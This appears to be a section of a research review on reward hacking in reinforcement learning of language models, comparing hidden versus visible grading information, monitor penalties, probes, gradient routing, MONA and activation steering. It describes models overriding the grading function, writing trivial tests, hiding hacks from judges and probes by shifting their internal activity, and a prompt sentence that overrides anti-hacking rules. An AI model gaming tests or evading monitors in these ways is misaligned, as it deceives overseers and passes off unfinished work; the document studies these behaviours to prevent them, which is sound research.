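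This conflict is easier to avoid when checking an answer is much simpler than finding it. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, the agent must find an input that triggers a known fault in a program. The grader checks the fault type and crash location, which come from an automatic error report. Xiaomi writes the task description from the same report, so the agent knows exactly which crash the grader will accept. The agent also receives the compiled program, because a security researcher would normally have one to test, and only the input that causes the crash is hidden.

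## Should grading information be hidden, or left visible and handled another way?

Developers who find a leak can make the environment harder to exploit, or leave the leak open and change what the model learns from it. *a quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, divides its proposals in roughly this way. Few people would defend keeping a stored solution that was left in the sandbox by accident. The choice is harder for tests and feedback, because honest agents use them too.

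### The case for hiding

A policy's actions depend on what is in its context, so it can't use an answer key that never appears there. Reinforcement learning also strengthens only behavior that the policy tries, so it can't strengthen an exploit that the policy never finds.

*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) supports the second point. The study trained a small model on maths problems graded by language-model judges and tracked 14 tricks that can fool such judges, such as opening an answer with "Thought process:". Whether a trick took over depended on how readily the judge accepted it and how readily the model tried it. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the trick that took over ranked first on neither measure. Tricks took hold only on hard prompts, where an accepted trick earned about 2.6 times the advantage it earned on easy ones. Hiding the grader should make the model less likely to try a trick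 that works, even if the grader's weakness remains.

Hiding grading information also doesn't require the developer to recognise exploits. An agent can't copy an answer key that has been deleted, whereas a developer who penalises copying has to catch it each time.

### The case for leaving it visible

Working programmers see tests, error messages and old commits, and agents that work alongside them will too. An agent trained only in environments that hide this material has had no practice in using it well. *ImpossibleBench* found that hiding tests also lowers honest performance.

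Sealing is also rarely complete. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) used one agent to attack benchmarks and another to repair them. The repairs cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics chips, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench. Patching can also make exploits harder to see. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models against simulated rules for areas such as credit cards and drug patents, and kept closing the loopholes the models found. Later exploits often worked the same way as earlier ones but appeared to comply with the new wording, and they persisted unless a patch repaired the reward itself. Christiano argues that even with perfect sealing, a capable model could still guess what the grader accepts.

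A sealed environment can also hide an agent's willingness to cheat. An agent that would copy an answer key and one that never would can have identical records if neither sees a key. Developers could use deliberately exploitable tasks, or "canaries", to tell them apart, though EleutherAI lists their effectiveness as an open question. *reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation* proposes letting models report loopholes during training. Judges would check each report against what the model did. Tasks believed to be secure would expose false reports, and planted loopholes would provide another check.

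Supporters of hiding can reasonably reply that a developer could seal the training environments and still put canaries in an evaluation, where no reward changes the weights. That would reveal a bad disposition without reinforcing it, but to correct the disposition, the developer needs some way to train on episodes in which the exploit is available.

### A prompt that names the grader's function

*Steering RL Training*, a post from December 2025, compared several ways to do this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that it could replace that function by defining another with the same name. In the library task, the agent could submit a faulty `is_open` together with a `run_tests()` that checks nothing, and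 earn the full reward.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within about 80–100 training steps. Afterwards it hacked 79% of the time on test problems, even though the researchers varied the name of the grading function. In another 14% of cases, it replaced the function even though it also solved the problem.

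The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected hacks, and they tried two ways of handling flagged attempts. With a penalty, a flagged attempt lost as much reward as a correct solution earned. With screening, it was left out of the weight update. The monitors included a perfect one based on the real tests, copies of it with random errors, a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5), and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They trained each version three times.

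| Training | Hacking afterwards | Honest coding |
|---|---|---|
| No loophole | About 0% | The baseline for comparison |
| Loophole, no intervention | 79% | Correct answers declined late in some runs |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% | Above the baseline |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% | Above the baseline |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% on average; one run learned to hack | Lower than with the perfect monitor |
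| Probe, penalty | 0% | Better than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | One run learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | Largely suppressed | Clearly reduced |
| Judge, screening | Two runs learned to hack | Clearly reduced |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost complete | Reduced most by the prompt that protected best |

The results with the perfect monitor show that a model can train with a visible loophole and still learn to code honestly. Real developers have no such monitor. If they did, they could use its verdict as the reward. Screening may have done slightly worse because it removed successful hacks but kept attempts that both solved the problem and replaced the function. Those attempts continued to reinforce the habit of replacing it.

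The experiment can't show how much harm came from naming the function, because the version without the loophole both left out the name and stopped the model from replacing the function. A developer could also have closed the loophole while keeping the name in the prompt, by loading the real function after the model's code.

### What decides whether a penalty works

In a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same model for twice as long on the coding task and repeated every experiment ten times. This time, ordinary probes and judges failed. Most runs learned to hack despite the penalty, and honest performance was far below that of a model trained without the loophole.

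A simple calculation shows how demanding the task is. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor labels a share $a$ of attempts correctly and honest attempts succeed with probability $s$, the expected rewards are:

$$\text{hack} = 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest} = 3s + 3a - 2.5$$

Hacking therefore earns more reward whenever $s < 2(1-a)$. With a 90% accurate monitor, this happens when honest attempts succeed less than 20% of the time, the model's starting rate on the standard problems. Wong and colleagues give the example of a 35% success rate, where hacking earns 0.8 and honest work about 1.25.

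The calculation also suggests why easier problems reduce hacking. Without a monitor, models learned to hack in all runs on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on an easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later.

The formula assumes that the monitor errs at random, but real monitors err in patterns that a policy can learn. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy. When the judge penalised hacks, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Hacks with these features fooled the judge slightly more often. The tricks also worked on judges not used in training. One judge's accuracy fell by 43% during the training runs that used it, and the accuracy of three others fell by 30–34% on the same outputs.

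When probes were used to detect hacks, the model first found kinds of hack that the probe had always missed. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. This second evasion is more worrying because it could also mislead other tools that read a model's internal activity. Screening prevented this change in internal activity, though models still hacked in ways the probe missed.

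Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers. A weak penalty had little effect because the model could get more reward by hacking even without evading the monitor.

*Steering RL Training* reported 0% for its probe, but that probe was trained on examples of the loophole itself, while the ordinary probe in the later study was trained on unrelated data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from their own runs, it suppressed hacking, and they saw no evasion when they repeated those same runs. In new runs, the model's internal activity still shifted to evade the probe. Developers can't collect examples of an exploit they have never seen, so the kind of probe that works best is little help against an unknown leak.

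Better design did help in a medical chat task that partly rewarded the model for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Easier questions and better monitoring reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without that reward. Wong and colleagues still conclude that monitoring cannot replace careful environment design.

### Do penalties teach concealment?

The main objection to penalties is that a policy can avoid them either by behaving honestly or by hacking in a way the monitor misses. The objection had already arisen from OpenAI's experiment with a monitor of the agent's reasoning, and the results above support it.

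Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show the second outcome in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They used the number puzzle of Khalifa and colleagues, in which a model can pass by rewriting the test. Their monitor detected when the model replaced the test with a trivial one, but not when it removed a rule from the test. When detected hacks were penalised, the model stopped writing trivial tests and removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

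Their alternative uses the monitor without changing the reward. Before training, they add two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged attempts update both sets, while flagged attempts update only the second, which they delete after training. Training gives the model no incentive to hide a hack, because being flagged doesn't lower its reward. Before the deletion, the model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never hacked, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

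The method may have worked partly because the model learned the easily detected hack first and then had little to gain from finding others. Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties teach concealment in practice. Their method also often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalties did. If the model only hacks during training, it never practises the intended task, and deleting the extra parameters can't supply that skill.

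Inoculation prompting also gives the model no reason to hide its hacking. In Anthropic's experiment, it reduced wider misalignment, though the hacking continued. How the model is given permission to hack seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

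### Changing internal representations

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) changed Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity while it worked on *ImpossibleBench* contest problems, where a visible test contradicts the task. They left the tests and the model's weights unchanged.

They first compared the model's activity when it decided to hack with its activity when it declined. The difference gives a direction $v$ in the space of possible activations. At each step of the model's reasoning, they measured how far the activation $h$ pointed in that direction and removed anything above a threshold $\tau$:

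$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\, v$$

Activity below the threshold stays the same, which should limit side effects. Other versions add a fixed amount of a chosen direction at every step, or find the direction by optimisation.

| Method | Hacked impossible tasks | Submitted honestly on them | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
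| Cap, mild threshold | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap, stricter threshold | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Optimised direction, best setting | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the differences in the last column could be chance. Written rules did about as well as the internal changes, but they were easy to override. When the researchers added a sentence to the task saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any conflicting rule did not apply, most of the hacking returned. They did not report trying the same attack on the internal changes.

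Such interventions don't teach concealment as long as they stay out of training, because the model is never rewarded for evading them. The probes in Wong and colleagues' study show the risk of including similar measurements in the reward. Keeping the interventions out of training also has a drawback, because training still reinforces any exploit it contains, and the developer has to suppress the result in every later run. Meek and colleagues also note that the model tends to refuse to hack just before it submits its work. The interventions may therefore work partly by pushing the model to finish, which is the right response to an impossible task but could hurt performance on a difficult one.

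### When the agent writes the tests

Sometimes the agent produces the grading information itself, so it can't be hidden from the agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) studies an agent that first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which those tests score. A language model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem.

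For the library task, the agent could write ten correct tests that all use ordinary weekdays. A function that always answers yes would then pass every one. Suppose that varied tests would be just as correct, but that the agent's code would pass only six of the ten:

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary weekdays | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Varied dates | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

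Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total reward, so it favours the easy tests. MONA credits each step only with its own reward, so both sets of tests earn 1.0 and the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier.

In the experiment, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash and ten runs of each agent, the ordinary agent learned to write simple tests and scored highly on them, but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held out. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on the held-out tests. Both agents had the same rewards available, and MONA never had to detect a hack.

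A system that scores single steps still needs a way to judge plans. In MONA, an overseer approves each step according to how useful it looks, without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results instead, reward hacking returned.

In their second experiment, an agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The data made nationality useful for the decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, but the MONA agent did not. The penalty may not have caused this hiding, because the model seems to have been reluctant to mention nationality before training began. Even when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it once, the ordinary agent still hid its references to nationality.

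MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. An agent that can see the tests could still special-case them while writing its code, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The method might discourage an agent from searching the repository for the finished fix, since the search helps only if the agent later copies what it finds. But an overseer might well approve of reading the repository's history, because that is normal engineering. The method can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems.

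### The first leak

Both sides can agree that a model never exposed to leaked grading information in training has not learned to exploit it. They disagree about what the model will do when it first finds such information in deployment. Keeping leaks out of training should keep the model honest if exploitation is mainly a learned habit, but it will only delay the problem if the model already tends to do whatever earns a passing grade.

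*Steering RL Training* offers the most direct evidence for the first view. The model trained without the loophole almost never used it when the researchers later made it available. It used the loophole no more often than the model trained with a perfect monitor, and far less often than the one left to hack. But it had almost never hacked before training either, so clean training preserved its behaviour and did not necessarily make it resistant. In two other versions, the prompt included an evaluation function with the first ten tests, and the cleanly trained model sometimes exploited those. The researchers ran each of these versions only once.

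Ward and colleagues' experiment with coding agents points towards the second view. They trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts from *Terminal Wrench*, after removing every transcript that contained a hack. The model rarely hacked under ordinary instructions, but when the prompt told it to subvert the task, it hacked in about 30% of cases, the same rate as before training. Another version, trained on hacks with extra parameters that were then removed, never hacked when given that prompt. This test measures willingness to hack on request, which may just be obedience, and each figure comes from a single training run.

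In *COBALT*, which offers a closer comparison for feedback, training with only accurate feedback made Qwen3 8B follow false tests more often, while including some false feedback made it follow them less often. The model learned to resist misleading information by training in an environment where following it didn't increase its reward. An agent that can read a leaked answer key is in a different situation, because copying the key does increase its reward unless a developer changes the reward or blocks the update.

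All these models are small, and most trained on short tasks. A frontier model may also have learned about leaks from its pretraining text before it first encounters one, as the DeepSeek model in Gui's sealed repository perhaps had.
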